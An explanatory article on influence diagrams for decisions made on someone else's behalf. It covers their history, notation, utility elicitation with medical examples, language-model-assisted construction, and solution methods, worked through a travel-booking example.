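# Influence diagrams for decisions under uncertain user preferences

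## What an influence diagram is and where it came from

An influence diagram is a directed graph that represents a decision under uncertainty. Its nodes stand for the decision maker's choices, the uncertain quantities, and the value of the possible outcomes. Its arrows show which of these depend on which others, and what the decision maker will know when making each choice. Once the nodes have probabilities and utilities, a computer can calculate the best choice. Decision analysts, who apply probability and utility theory to practical choices in business and government, developed the diagrams in the 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted them, often under the name "decision networks".

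Many decisions of this kind are made on behalf of someone else, as when a doctor chooses a treatment for a patient or a program books a trip for its user. The value of an outcome then depends on the other person's preferences, which the decision maker may know only in part and which the decision itself may change. An ordinary influence diagram leaves out both complications, since it has one decision maker and the preferences are known and fixed.

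### From trees to diagrams

Before the 1970s, analysts mostly drew decision trees. A tree branches at every choice and every uncertain event, so each path from root to tip is one complete scenario. In 1973, the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and estimate the value of the agency's intelligence about them. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, an account from inside the project, there were too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The analysts wanted smaller trees that needed fewer probability judgments, and only later found that the new diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers. According to Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy's *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, Allen Miller invented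 the notation and Ronald Howard coined the name.

The earliest of that work was classified, and the open literature begins with *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, a 1976 SRI report by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice, which *Influence Diagram Retrospective* lists among its sources. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the report under a contract that began in 1974. According to Miller in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, one aim of the contract was to develop a general scheme for describing decision problems, on which SRI could then build computer aids.

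Howard and James Matheson wrote the paper that most people cite. Sources differ on its date: *Influence Diagrams*, an appendix to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, gives 1980, while Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, refers to a technical report of 1981. The paper appeared in a two-volume collection as Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, and in a journal only two decades later, as Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*. Horvitz, who edited the journal issue, explained that until then readers had to track down the report, with varying amounts of effort. Howard and Matheson wanted a single description of a problem that a computer could process and that people without mathematical training could read.

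### Nodes and arrows

An assistant, which can be a person or a program, has to book Alice a trip before anybody knows the weather. The options are Beach and City, and the probability of sun is 0.7. Suppose for now that Alice is an outdoor type and the assistant knows it. Beach is worth 100 to her in sun and 20 in rain, and City is worth 50 whatever the weather.

The diagram for this has three nodes, one of each basic type. A rectangle labelled Trip is the decision node, with Beach and City as its possible values. An oval labelled Weather is a chance node, an uncertain quantity with a probability distribution. A diamond labelled Alice's Utility is the utility node (many authors say "value node"), and it holds the function that assigns a number to each combination of trip and weather. Trip and Weather each have an arrow to Alice's Utility.

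Howard and Matheson's formal definition lists only decision nodes and chance nodes, and their examples treat value as one more variable. Later authors gave value its own node type. They also use a variant of the chance node called the deterministic node, which they draw as a double oval. The values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, fully determine its value. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a contest in which two coin spins determine the prize. Someone who hasn't seen both spins may be unsure of the prize, so it counts as an uncertain quantity even though it has no randomness of its own.

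An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it enters. An arrow into the utility node comes from something that affects the outcome's worth. Alice's utility node has two arrows entering it because she cares about where she goes and the weather there.

An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities at that node may depend on the parent's value. If the assistant can consult a weather forecast, the diagram gains an oval labelled Forecast with an arrow into it from Weather, because a forecast of sun is more probable when sun is on the way. Such an arrow need not represent a cause, though reading it as one is harmless here. Howard and Matheson call the ordering among chance nodes "somewhat arbitrary". An analyst can often reverse an arrow and get an equivalent diagram by using Bayes' rule, the formula for turning the probability of A given B into that of B given A, though this sometimes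 requires extra arrows. According to the *Handbook* appendix, Howard therefore came to prefer the term "relevance" to "influence", since knowing one quantity is relevant to knowing the other. Shachter points out, however, that a decision maker who draws an arrow out of a decision node believes that the choice will have some effect on the world. Causal influence diagrams, a later development, extend this causal reading to every arrow.

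An arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the decision maker will know the value at its tail when making the choice. In Alice's diagram no arrow runs from Weather to Trip, because the assistant books without knowing the weather. If the assistant reads the forecast first, an arrow runs from Forecast to Trip. Information arcs show only what the decision maker has observed by the time of the decision. The best choice depends on everything in the diagram, including the probabilities and utilities, so Shachter warns against reading the arcs as a list of what the decision "depends on", as newcomers often do.

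Missing arrows matter at least as much as drawn ones. An arrow between two chance nodes means that one may depend on the other, not that it must, so adding an arrow never makes the diagram false, provided it creates no cycle, but deleting one can. Howard and Matheson give the example of a used-car buyer who can pay for one of several tests before deciding whether to buy. They draw no arrow from the choice of test to the condition of the car, explaining that the seller will not swap the car after learning which test the buyer has picked. If the seller might do so, the diagram would need that arrow. Alice's diagram likewise has no arrow from Trip to Weather, and nobody will dispute that omission. It is harder to say whether an arrow from a decision to a person's preferences can be left out as safely.

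### Cycles, value and memory

An influence diagram must follow three rules. The first is that it can't contain cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Analysts compute the probability of a complete scenario by multiplying the probability of each quantity given its parents. This requires an order in which parents come before children, which a cycle doesn't have. Analysts can still model feedback by spreading it out over time. For example, Shachter represents a market in which price and quantity affect each other as a sequence, where the price in one period affects the quantity in the next, and so on.

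The second rule requires one overall measure of value. Howard and Matheson work through a regulator's choice to ban, restrict or permit a chemical that may cause cancer. A ban forces industry into a substitute process costing $5 million, a restriction costs $1 million, and permission costs nothing. The regulator must also consider the cost of the cancers, which depends on how carcinogenic the chemical is and how much of it people are exposed to. To compare the two kinds of loss, the analysts put both in dollars and add them. Someone must decide how many dollars a case of cancer counts for, because the diagram can't determine that. The average total cost is $2.2 million for restricting and, calculated from their figures, $5 million for banning and $12 million for permitting, so restricting is the best choice. A diagram may contain several utility nodes, one per concern, as long as there is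 a rule for combining them into a single total, usually addition.

The third rule is no forgetting, which means that a decision maker facing several choices in turn makes each one knowing all the earlier choices and everything observed before them. Suppose the assistant first decides whether to pay for a forecast and then books. When it books, it still knows whether it paid and what the forecast was. Analysts usually leave out the arcs this rule implies to reduce clutter in the drawing. The rule is an idealisation, since people and many programs forget, and Howard and Matheson did not build it into their basic definition. They allowed diagrams in which several people who share the same background beliefs make decisions based on different observations. They reserved the term "decision network" for diagrams with a single decision maker who forgets nothing, though most writers now treat the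 two names as synonyms.

### Policies and expected utility

A complete influence diagram consists of a directed graph without cycles and data for each node. A decision node has a list of options but no probabilities, because the analysis has to find which option to choose. A chance node X has a conditional probability distribution P(x | pa(X)), where pa(X) stands for the values of X's parents. A deterministic node has a function of its parents' values instead of a distribution. A utility node has a function u of its parents' values.

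Solving an influence diagram produces a policy, a rule that gives a choice for every possible state of information. Without a forecast, the assistant has only one state of information, so there are two policies, booking Beach and booking City. With a forecast of either sun or rain, there are four: always book Beach, always book City, follow the forecast, or do the opposite. With ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 states of information and 2 to the power 1,024 policies for a single two-way choice, so solving a large diagram requires a better method than trying every policy.

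Once a policy δ has settled the decisions, every combination of values for the chance nodes has a definite probability and a definite utility. The expected utility of the policy is the average of those utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(δ) = Σₓ [ Πᵢ P(xᵢ | pa(Xᵢ)) ] × [ Σₖ uₖ(pa(Uₖ)) ]

The outer sum runs over all combinations x of values for the chance nodes, with each decision set as δ prescribes. The product multiplies the conditional probabilities of the chance nodes, and the inner sum adds the values of the utility nodes. An optimal policy maximizes EU(δ).

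For outdoor Alice, the formula gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 for Beach and 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 50 for City, so the assistant should book Beach.

If Alice were a culture type, Beach would be worth 40 to her in sun and 0 in rain, and City would be worth 80. Only the utility function in the diamond would change, not the graph or the probability of sun.

| Alice's type | Beach in sun | Beach in rain | City in any weather | Expected utility of Beach | Expected utility of City |
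|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor (O) | 100 | 20 | 50 | 76 | 50 |
| Culture (C) | 40 | 0 | 80 | 28 | 80 |

Both cases are easy when the assistant knows the type, and they require opposite bookings. If the assistant does not know the type, then the type is another uncertain quantity, and the diagram as drawn has no node for it.

### What the utility numbers mean

The numbers in the table represent which gambles Alice would take, not prices or marks out of a hundred. For the outdoor type, City is worth 50, a rainy beach 20 and a sunny beach 100. If p is the probability of sun, solving 100p + 20(1 − p) = 50 gives p = 0.375. Alice would therefore not mind which trip she got if the probability of sun were 37.5%, and she would prefer the beach if it were higher.

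Any other numbers that yield the same points of indifference work equally well, so the analyst can choose the zero point and the size of the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u is a utility function for Alice, then so is a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because expected utilities are averages and change in the same way. Doubling every number in the outdoor row and adding 10 gives Beach an expected utility of 162 and City 110. Beach is still the better choice, and the point of indifference is still 0.375.

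A ranking of outcomes does not tell the assistant what to book, because the choice also depends on how strongly Alice prefers one outcome to another. If City's value rose from 50 to 90 and the others stayed the same, Alice would still rank a sunny beach first, City second and a rainy beach last, but City would now beat Beach by 90 to 76. Somebody therefore has to find out how strong her preferences are, which takes careful questioning.

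Each utility function can also be rescaled separately, so the theory so far doesn't determine how a point on the outdoor scale compares with a point on the culture scale. The table assumes the two scales are comparable, but this assumption doesn't affect the decision as long as the assistant knows Alice's type.

### How much smaller the diagram is

For Alice's trip, the two notations are about equally convenient. The tree has four paths (two trips times two weathers), and the diagram has three nodes and two arrows. Adding the forecast doubles the tree to eight paths, while the diagram gains one node and two arrows. The tree's branches must also follow the order in which the assistant learns things, so the forecast comes first, then the booking, then the weather. But it is more natural to ask a meteorologist how often the forecast is right when the weather turns out sunny, which is the probability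 of the forecast given the weather. An analyst has to convert those numbers with Bayes' rule before drawing the tree, but can use them in the diagram as the meteorologist gave them.

As variables are added, a decision tree grows much faster than an influence diagram. With one two-way choice and ten two-valued uncertain quantities, the tree has 2,048 paths. The diagram has twelve nodes and needs at most forty probabilities if no chance node has more than two parents.

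That saving comes from the missing arrows rather than the drawing style. If each of the ten quantities depended on all those before it, the chance nodes would need 1,023 probabilities in total. A utility node with all eleven variables as parents would need a table with one entry for each path through the tree, unless its function could be written as a sum of smaller ones. An influence diagram is compact when the problem contains a good deal of independence and the analyst correctly identifies where it is.

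Trees also still work better for lopsided problems, where some choices or events arise only in some scenarios. Bielza and colleagues discuss a power company that may test the components of an advanced reactor before deciding whether to build that design, a conventional one or none. There is no test result if the company skips the test, and the regulator will not license the advanced design if the result is bad. A tree omits the branches that cannot occur and has 21 scenarios. An ordinary influence diagram needs a dummy test result meaning "no test" and a huge artificial penalty to rule out the forbidden reactor. When Bielza and colleagues unfold that diagram into a tree, they count 144 scenarios. Several extensions of the notation exist mainly to handle lopsided problems better.

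## How a diagram and its utility function are built

Analysts build an influence diagram by asking the user about preferences and experts about the uncertain quantities. They usually settle the graph first and the numbers last.

### The order of work

The analyst first states who chooses, when, and between which options. In this example, the assistant can book Beach or City. The analysis compares only these options, so the diagram won't show if Alice would rather stay at home.

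The analyst next sets out what the user cares about. *Modeling challenges with influence diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) describes the standard method, which is to write the overall aim at the top of a tree and split it into more specific objectives. The analyst keeps an objective only if leaving it out could change the best course of action. Each objective at the bottom of the tree gets an attribute, a variable that measures how far an outcome achieves it. Some attributes have a natural unit, such as money, while others need a scale made up for the purpose.

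The attributes become parents of the utility node, and the analyst works backwards from them, adding the variables that affect each attribute, then the variables that affect those. Alice cares about sunshine, so the diagram includes Weather. Air pressure affects the weather, but the probability of 0.7 already accounts for it, so it needs its own node only if the assistant will observe it before booking. For each decision, the analyst then asks what the decision maker will know when making it, and draws information arcs from those variables to the decision.

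Every variable also needs a precise definition. "Sun" might mean a cloudless weekend or a dry afternoon, and two forecasters who disagree about its probability may have different events in mind. A better definition is "at least six hours of sunshine at the resort's weather station on Saturday", because anyone could look up the answer afterwards.

The analyst asks for probabilities only after this. Bielza and colleagues describe an interview protocol developed at SRI for eliciting them. The interviewer explains the purpose, checks whether the expert has any reason to slant the answers, defines the quantity, and warns the expert about common biases, such as anchoring, where people start from a convenient first guess and adjust it too little. The interviewer then records the judgments and checks them, for instance by offering bets.

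The protocol can take thirty minutes per number, so analysts look for ways to ask for fewer numbers. Bielza and colleagues describe a diagram for treating jaundice in newborn babies. Its total cost, on a five-level scale, depends on five treatment decisions with three options each, which requires 972 probabilities. Adding up the cost one treatment at a time reduces this to 216, and using the fact that a running total never falls reduces it to 126. At thirty minutes per probability, the interviews would take 63 hours instead of 486.

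In practice the steps overlap. Analysts often return to the graph when they have trouble with the numbers, so Bielza and colleagues recommend building a rough prototype and refining it.

### A real case: prenatal testing

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a simplified version of a diagram from Stanford Medical Informatics. The diagram covers two decisions a pregnant woman may face. She first decides whether to test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, using either chorionic villus sampling (CVS) or amniocentesis. She then decides whether to end the pregnancy, and an information arc shows that she will know any test result by then.

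The probability of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age. Both tests add to the risk of miscarriage, CVS more so, but CVS is more accurate and doctors can perform it earlier. A miscarriage or a termination may reduce the chance of a later pregnancy. The woman's utility depends on five attributes, whose values Chajewska and Koller (2000) list in *Utilities as Random Variables*:

| Attribute | Possible values |
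|---|---|
| Testing | None, CVS, amniocentesis |
| Status of the fetus | Normal, Down's syndrome |
| Loss of the pregnancy | None, miscarriage, termination |
| Knowledge of the fetus's status | None, accurate, inaccurate |
| Later successful pregnancy | Yes, no |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes. Some can't happen, such as an accurate test result without a test. Chajewska and Koller still count 66 after removing very unlikely outcomes and simplifying, and each of the 66 needs a utility.

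### The standard gamble

The classic way to assess a utility is the standard gamble, which measures how much someone wants an outcome by the risk they would run to get it. To find what City is worth to Alice if she is an outdoor type, the analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Take the best and worst outcomes and assign them two numbers to fix the scale. For outdoor Alice, a sunny beach gets 100 and a rainy beach gets 20.
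2. Offer her a choice between City for certain and a gamble that gives a sunny beach with probability p and a rainy beach otherwise.
3. Change p until she has no preference. At 0.9 she takes the gamble and at 0.1 she takes City. After a few more questions, she can't choose between them at 0.375.
4. Set the two utilities equal: u(City) = 0.375 × 100 + 0.625 × 20 = 50.

If Alice is a culture type, City is her best outcome, so the question has to be about the sunny beach instead. She would be indifferent between a sunny beach for certain and an even chance of City or a rainy beach, so the sunny beach has a utility of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40.

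City is the better booking for Alice only if her point of indifference is above 0.7, the probability of sun, so the analyst doesn't need its exact value. One question at p = 0.7 would be enough, but answering it is the same as making the booking decision. The gamble is more useful in larger problems, where a computer can use answers about simple gambles to compare policies that nobody could compare directly. The analyst then also has to work out which questions to ask.

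In medicine, the gamble often involves death. In a typical question from Chajewska and colleagues, a patient imagines a health condition and a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise kills painlessly. The interviewer repeats the question with different values of p, then moves on to the next outcome. In the prenatal-testing work, interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour. At that speed, 66 outcomes take more than six hours and 108 take nearly eleven. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

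### Splitting the utility function

The way to shorten the interview is to find structure in the preferences. Suppose Alice also cares about the hotel and the price, with three levels of each. Two trips, two kinds of weather, three hotels and three prices make 36 outcomes. But if the hotel and the price each add the same amount whatever else happens, her utility is a sum:

u = u₁(trip, weather) + u₂(hotel) + u₃(price)

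The three tables have 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 entries. Trip and weather have to be in the same table because sun adds 80 to the value of the beach for outdoor Alice but nothing to the value of the city.

A utility function is additive over groups of variables if it is a sum of smaller functions, one per group, and no variable belongs to two groups. A generalized additive function is also a sum, but its groups may overlap. If a good hotel matters more to Alice when it rains, weather has to appear in two tables:

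u = u₁(trip, weather) + u₂(weather, hotel) + u₃(price)

This has 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 entries, still far fewer than 36. In the diagram, each smaller function can have its own utility node.

Gambles can test whether a person's preferences are additive. Shoham (1997), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, uses an example in which being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, healthy and poor 2, sick and wealthy 1, and sick and poor 0. One gamble gives each combination a probability of one quarter. Another gives a one-half chance of both health and wealth and a one-half chance of neither. Both offer the same chance of health and the same chance of wealth, so someone with additive preferences would be indifferent. But the expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, because this person values having both health and wealth more than the sum of their separate values. If having both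 were worth 3, each gamble would have an expected utility of 1.5 and the preferences would be additive.

In both versions of the example, the person prefers health to sickness however much money they have. Decision analysts call this utility independence, a weaker condition that is not enough here.

For the prenatal diagram, Chajewska and colleagues decompose the utility function into three functions with 27 parameters in total. The first covers testing and has 3 parameters. The second covers loss and later pregnancy and has 6, and the third covers knowledge, loss and the status of the fetus and has 18. Loss appears in two of these functions, so the utility function is generalized additive.

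Slightly fewer than 27 values are needed, because some table entries are redundant. For example, raising every entry in one table by 5 and lowering every entry in another by 5 leaves all the totals unchanged. Chajewska and Koller show how to count the independent parameters. With four three-valued variables in the groups {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the tables have 21 entries but only 17 independent parameters, compared with 81 outcomes. The same method gives 23 independent parameters for the prenatal decomposition. Two of these only fix the scale, so 21 well-chosen gambles would be enough, which would take about two hours at ten an hour.

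It is hard to tell whether a decomposition is right. Nobody can say what a miscarriage is worth to them without assuming something about the other attributes, so the analyst must ask about whole outcomes and infer the entries from the answers. People also find it hard to say how their own preferences break down. According to Chajewska and Koller, earlier researchers who looked for simple additive structure in databases of assessed utilities seldom found it. Generalized additive functions fit more cases but are harder to check in an interview. With the groups {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}, for example, none of the usual independence conditions holds, so the analyst has no simple question with which to test the decomposition.

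### When the methods disagree

Instead of the standard gamble, health economists often use the time trade-off, which *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* applies to a blistering skin disease. The interviewer asks whether the participant would rather live ten years in a described state of health or a shorter time t in full health, and varies t until the participant has no preference. The utility is t divided by ten, so someone indifferent at seven years gives the state a utility of 0.7.

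The two methods often disagree, even though both are meant to measure the same thing on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Chajewska and colleagues, citing 1989 work by Fromberg and Kane, describe it as well documented that different techniques produce very different results for the same person. This is plausibly because the gamble involves a risk of immediate death, which some people refuse to consider, and the trade-off removes years from the end of life, which some people barely value.

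Even a single method can give different answers. An interviewer can lower p in small steps, alternate between high and low values, or repeatedly halve the range. Chajewska and colleagues cite 1998 research that found the choice of sequence affects the final value. They add that people's answers are least reliable close to the point of indifference, and the standard gamble depends on those answers.

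Bielza and colleagues advise using several methods and working towards a consensus. Some studies use more than one method. *Health State Utility Associated with Parenteral Nutrition Requirement in Patients*, from Korea, combines the time trade-off with a rating scale and a standard health questionnaire. But a consensus figure depends partly on the interview, so an analyst who relies on one should check whether the person's other answers would lead to the same recommendation. For outdoor Alice they would, since the booking stays the same for any City value up to 76.

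Because interviews were long and unreliable, many clinicians used one utility function for all patients. Chajewska and colleagues report that this led to prenatal testing being recommended to every woman over 35. But when they analysed the diagram, the best choice depended heavily on the woman's utilities, especially her attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome. Two women of the same age with the same medical risks could therefore need opposite advice. Statistical models of many people's utilities offer a compromise between using one function for everyone and interviewing each patient in full.

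### Problems that resist the notation

Some decisions are hard to draw as influence diagrams no matter how well the analyst knows the preferences. Jensen and Nielsen (2011), in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty*, say that influence diagrams are limited to symmetric problems, in which every scenario contains the same variables in the same order. The reactor problem with the optional test is not symmetric, and neither is prenatal testing, since a woman who skips the test gets no result.

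The order of events can vary too. Bielza and colleagues describe a doctor who can order a blood test and a urine test for diabetes, in either order, before deciding on treatment. An ordinary diagram needs nodes for "first test" and "second test", each with every test as an option, plus artificial nodes for their results. This is manageable with two tests, but Bielza and colleagues say that a diagram with twenty would be too large to solve. Newer notations leave the order open, and solving the diagram determines it.

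Analysts can sometimes avoid such trouble by redefining the decisions, as they did in the jaundice diagram. Doctors needed at least six hours between treatments to see their effects, and the first 72 hours of life are the most critical, so the first version had twelve identical treatment decisions in a row. This would have allowed many sequences that the doctors' rules forbade. For example, a baby could have no more than two exchange transfusions (replacing the baby's blood), with light therapy before and after each. The analysts then noticed that doctors thought in packages, such as twelve hours of light, a transfusion, and twelve more hours of light. Making each package a single option cut the twelve decisions to five and ruled out many of the forbidden sequences, though the analysts still had to enforce some rules when solving the diagram.

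According to Bielza and colleagues, the discussions helped the doctors understand jaundice better and drastically reduced aggressive treatments. They credit this mostly to building the diagram rather than solving it. This is encouraging for the method, but it is the modellers' own account of their project.

### Diagrams drafted by language models

Since building a diagram takes so many hours of expert time, researchers have begun to give parts of the job to large language models.

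Part of building an influence diagram is drawing the graph. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a model receives a user's instruction and a list of the actions an AI agent can take. It identifies possible risks, then builds a causal influence diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. Another function checks the result, and the model refines the diagram in response to a further prompt. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), a human expert makes the judgments. The model suggests factors the expert might not think to mention. The expert then classifies as few scenarios as possible while the system reconstructs the rule behind the answers.

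Language models can also supply probabilities. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tests this on real-world Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with only chance nodes. Combining the models' estimates with data gave better probabilities than the data alone, even when there was a lot of data. Language models suit this task because many probabilities are public facts that someone has written down.

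Utilities are harder, and the proposals differ on where they should come from. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) puts the utility function in the prompt. The model's answer is the only decision node, and the model estimates each uncertain quantity separately before combining the estimates. Separate estimation works only if the expected utility splits into sums and products of single-variable terms, so the method depends on structure much as an interview does. *DecisionFlow* (2025) requires the model to infer the utility function from a written description of the situation.

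In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested a system that also constructs the utilities. The model lists the relevant unknown factors and describes in words how likely each value is, and the system converts those words into probabilities. The model then ranks possible outcomes, in batches, by how well they serve the user's goal. A standard statistical method turns the rankings into utilities, and ordinary code calculates which option has the highest expected utility.

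Liu and colleagues tested the system on 120 problems about which fruit a farmer should plant and 120 about which stock to buy for a month. Running on GPT-4, it chose the best option in 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, asked directly, chose the best option in 33.3% and 35.0%. Random guessing would be right in about 30% of the farming problems.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The farming problems are all the possible choices among the same seven fruits in the same year, so one correct ranking of the fruits would solve all 120. The probabilities also contributed little. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities in a smaller run, accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%. The models are old by now, so the scores are little evidence of how a current model would perform with or without the procedure.

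The choice of test is a larger problem for a user like Alice, because the correct answer was the fruit with the highest revenue or the stock with the highest return, which is the same for everyone. Liu and colleagues also compared the models' preference rankings with human judgments and found 65% to 70% agreement, compared with 77.5% between the human judges. But the judges were the researchers themselves, deciding which outcome better served a stated goal. A model cannot work out from Alice's goal of having a good holiday whether she would trade a guaranteed city break for a 37.5% chance of a sunny beach.

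## How a diagram is solved

A program could solve the diagram for Alice's trip by comparing every policy, but this is impossible for much larger problems. Most exact methods instead find the best choice for each state of information separately, starting with the last decision and working back.

Suppose again that Alice is an outdoor type and the assistant knows it. Before booking, the assistant reads a forecast that is right 90% of the time in either kind of weather.

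### Unrolling the diagram into a tree

*From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 1994) reports that analysts originally solved a diagram by turning it into a decision tree and working from the tips back to the root. At an uncertain event, the analyst averages the utilities of the branches. At a choice, the analyst keeps the best branch and crosses out the others. The remaining branches are the optimal policy.

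Alice's tree has to begin with the forecast, so the analyst needs Bayes' rule to find the probability of sun after each forecast. The first step is to multiply to get the probability of each combination:

| | Sun | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of sun | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Forecast of rain | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.34 |

Dividing by the row totals gives the probability of sun as 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.955 after a forecast of sun and 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.206 after a forecast of rain.

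City has an expected utility of 50 after either forecast. Beach has about 96.4 after a forecast of sun and about 36.5 after a forecast of rain. The assistant should therefore choose Beach after a forecast of sun and City after a forecast of rain, and the expected utility of doing so is 0.66 × 96.4 + 0.34 × 50 = 80.6.

This method is easy to follow, but it gives up the compactness that made the diagram worth drawing.

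### Reversing arrows and removing nodes

Olmsted, in a 1983 Stanford thesis, and Shachter, in a 1986 paper, showed how to solve the diagram directly. The method removes one node at a time until only a utility node remains. Its main tool is arc reversal, which flips an arrow between two chance nodes and recalculates their probabilities.

In Alice's diagram, reversing the arrow from Weather to Forecast is the Bayes step from the table above. Before the reversal, Weather holds the probability 0.7 and Forecast holds the accuracy of 90%. Afterwards, Forecast holds the probability 0.66, and Weather holds two probabilities, 0.955 and 0.206, one for each forecast.

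In general, take an arrow from X to Y. Let J stand for the parents that only X has, L for those that only Y has (apart from X), and K for those they share. The new probabilities are:

P(y | J, K, L) = Σₓ P(x | J, K) × P(y | x, K, L)

P(x | y, J, K, L) = P(x | J, K) × P(y | x, K, L) / P(y | J, K, L)

Reversing an arrow can add others, because each of its two nodes inherits the other's parents. Shachter gives the example of an HIV test, where risky behaviour affects infection, and infection and the type of test both affect the result. Reversing the arrow from infection to the result adds an arrow from risky behaviour to the result and another from the type of test to infection. The second is needed because the probability of infection given a positive result depends on how reliable the test is. An arrow from X to Y cannot be reversed if another directed path leads from X to Y, because the reversal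 would create a cycle.

With this tool, the program can solve Alice's diagram in four steps:

1. Reverse the arrow from Weather to Forecast. Weather now has only one child, Alice's Utility.
2. Remove Weather by averaging over it. Alice's Utility gains Forecast as a parent, and its table now holds the four expected utilities from the tree (96.4 and 50, 36.5 and 50).
3. Remove Trip by keeping the larger entry for each forecast, and record which trip it belongs to.
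4. Remove Forecast by averaging the two remaining numbers, which leaves 80.6.

The program can't remove Trip first, because the utility node initially has Weather as a parent and the decision maker won't have observed it. A decision can be removed only when the decision maker will have observed all the utility node's other parents. The program can delete a chance or decision node with no children at any time, because such a node doesn't affect the utility. Shachter's algorithm applies these rules in turn and works on any diagram whose decisions have a fixed order and whose decision maker forgets nothing.

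### Variable elimination

A program can also skip the reversals and work directly on the tables of probabilities and utilities. Suppose there are n decisions D₁ to Dₙ. Let I₀ be the chance nodes observed before the first decision, I₁ those observed between the first and the second, and so on, with Iₙ for those never observed before any decision. The highest achievable expected utility is:

Σ(I₀) max(D₁) Σ(I₁) max(D₂) … max(Dₙ) Σ(Iₙ) [ product of the probabilities × total utility ]

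Working from the inside out gives the algorithm known as variable elimination:

1. Sum out the chance nodes that are never observed before a decision.
2. Maximize over the last decision for each state of information, and record the choices.
3. Sum out the chance nodes observed between that decision and the one before it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier decision.

To sum out a variable, the program multiplies the tables that contain it and adds up the results over the variable's values. This takes less work than solving a tree because the program doesn't use the other tables in this step.

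For Alice, the first step sums out Weather:

| Forecast | Beach | City |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.63 × 100 + 0.03 × 20 = 63.6 | 0.66 × 50 = 33 |
| Rain | 0.07 × 100 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.4 | 0.34 × 50 = 17 |

The larger entries, 63.6 for Beach and 17 for City, add up to 80.6. The program never had to divide, because each entry already includes the probability of its forecast.

The program can swap the order of two sums or two maximizations, but not of a sum and a maximization. If it sums over both Weather and Forecast before it maximizes, Beach totals 63.6 + 12.4 = 76 and City totals 50, so the answer is 76. If it maximizes before either sum, it picks the better trip for each kind of weather and gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85.

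All three answers are correct, but for different problems. The assistant gets 76 with no forecast, 80.6 with the forecast, and 85 if it knows the weather. A maximum taken before a sum can use a different choice for each value of the summed variable, which is only possible if the decision maker knows that value. For any function f of a choice d and a quantity x, therefore:

max(d) Σ(x) f(x, d) ≤ Σ(x) max(d) f(x, d)

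A program that moved a maximum to the wrong side of a sum would overstate or understate what the assistant knows. Keeping maxima and sums in the required order also adds computing time. In a diagram with only chance nodes, every operation is a sum, so the program can choose the fastest order, but in an influence diagram the timing of the decisions rules out many orders.

### What the forecast is worth

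The value of information is the difference between the best expected utility with and without an information arc. The forecast is worth 80.6 − 76 = 4.6 to Alice, and a perfect forecast would be worth 85 − 76 = 9. Decision analysts call the perfect case clairvoyance. Nobody can supply it, but as Shachter points out, its value is an upper limit on what any information about the weather could be worth. If a forecast costs Alice the equivalent of 10 units of utility, the assistant can reject it without checking how accurate it is.

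Free information never has a negative value in these calculations, because the decision maker can ignore it, but it can have no value. If the forecast is right with probability q, following it gives an expected utility of 41 + 44q, which exceeds the 76 from always booking Beach only when q is above about 0.795. With a forecast that is right 75% of the time, the probability of sun after a forecast of rain is still 0.4375. Outdoor Alice prefers the beach whenever that probability is above 0.375, so the assistant would book Beach whatever the forecast.

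The same subtraction can put a value on asking Alice about her own preferences.

The calculation needs care when the decision affects the quantity to be learned. Shachter describes a patient who may have a dangerous brain infection and must choose whether to take a drug with serious side effects. She can't learn whether she recovers before choosing the treatment, because recovery depends on the treatment, and the extra information arc would create a cycle. The analyst can avoid this problem by splitting such a quantity in two. For example, an oil prospector's drilling cost depends on whether she drills. The analyst adds a chance node for what drilling would cost if she did it, which her choice doesn't affect, and makes the actual cost a deterministic function of that node and the decision. It then makes sense to ask what she would pay to learn what drilling would cost before deciding. A diagram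 is in canonical form when every quantity affected by a decision is split this way.

### Observations that cannot matter

Some observations have no value under any probabilities and utilities, and a program can identify them from the arrows alone. Suppose a newspaper reprints the forecast, occasionally with a misprint, and the assistant reads both the newspaper and the original. The newspaper adds nothing, because it is connected to the weather only through the forecast.

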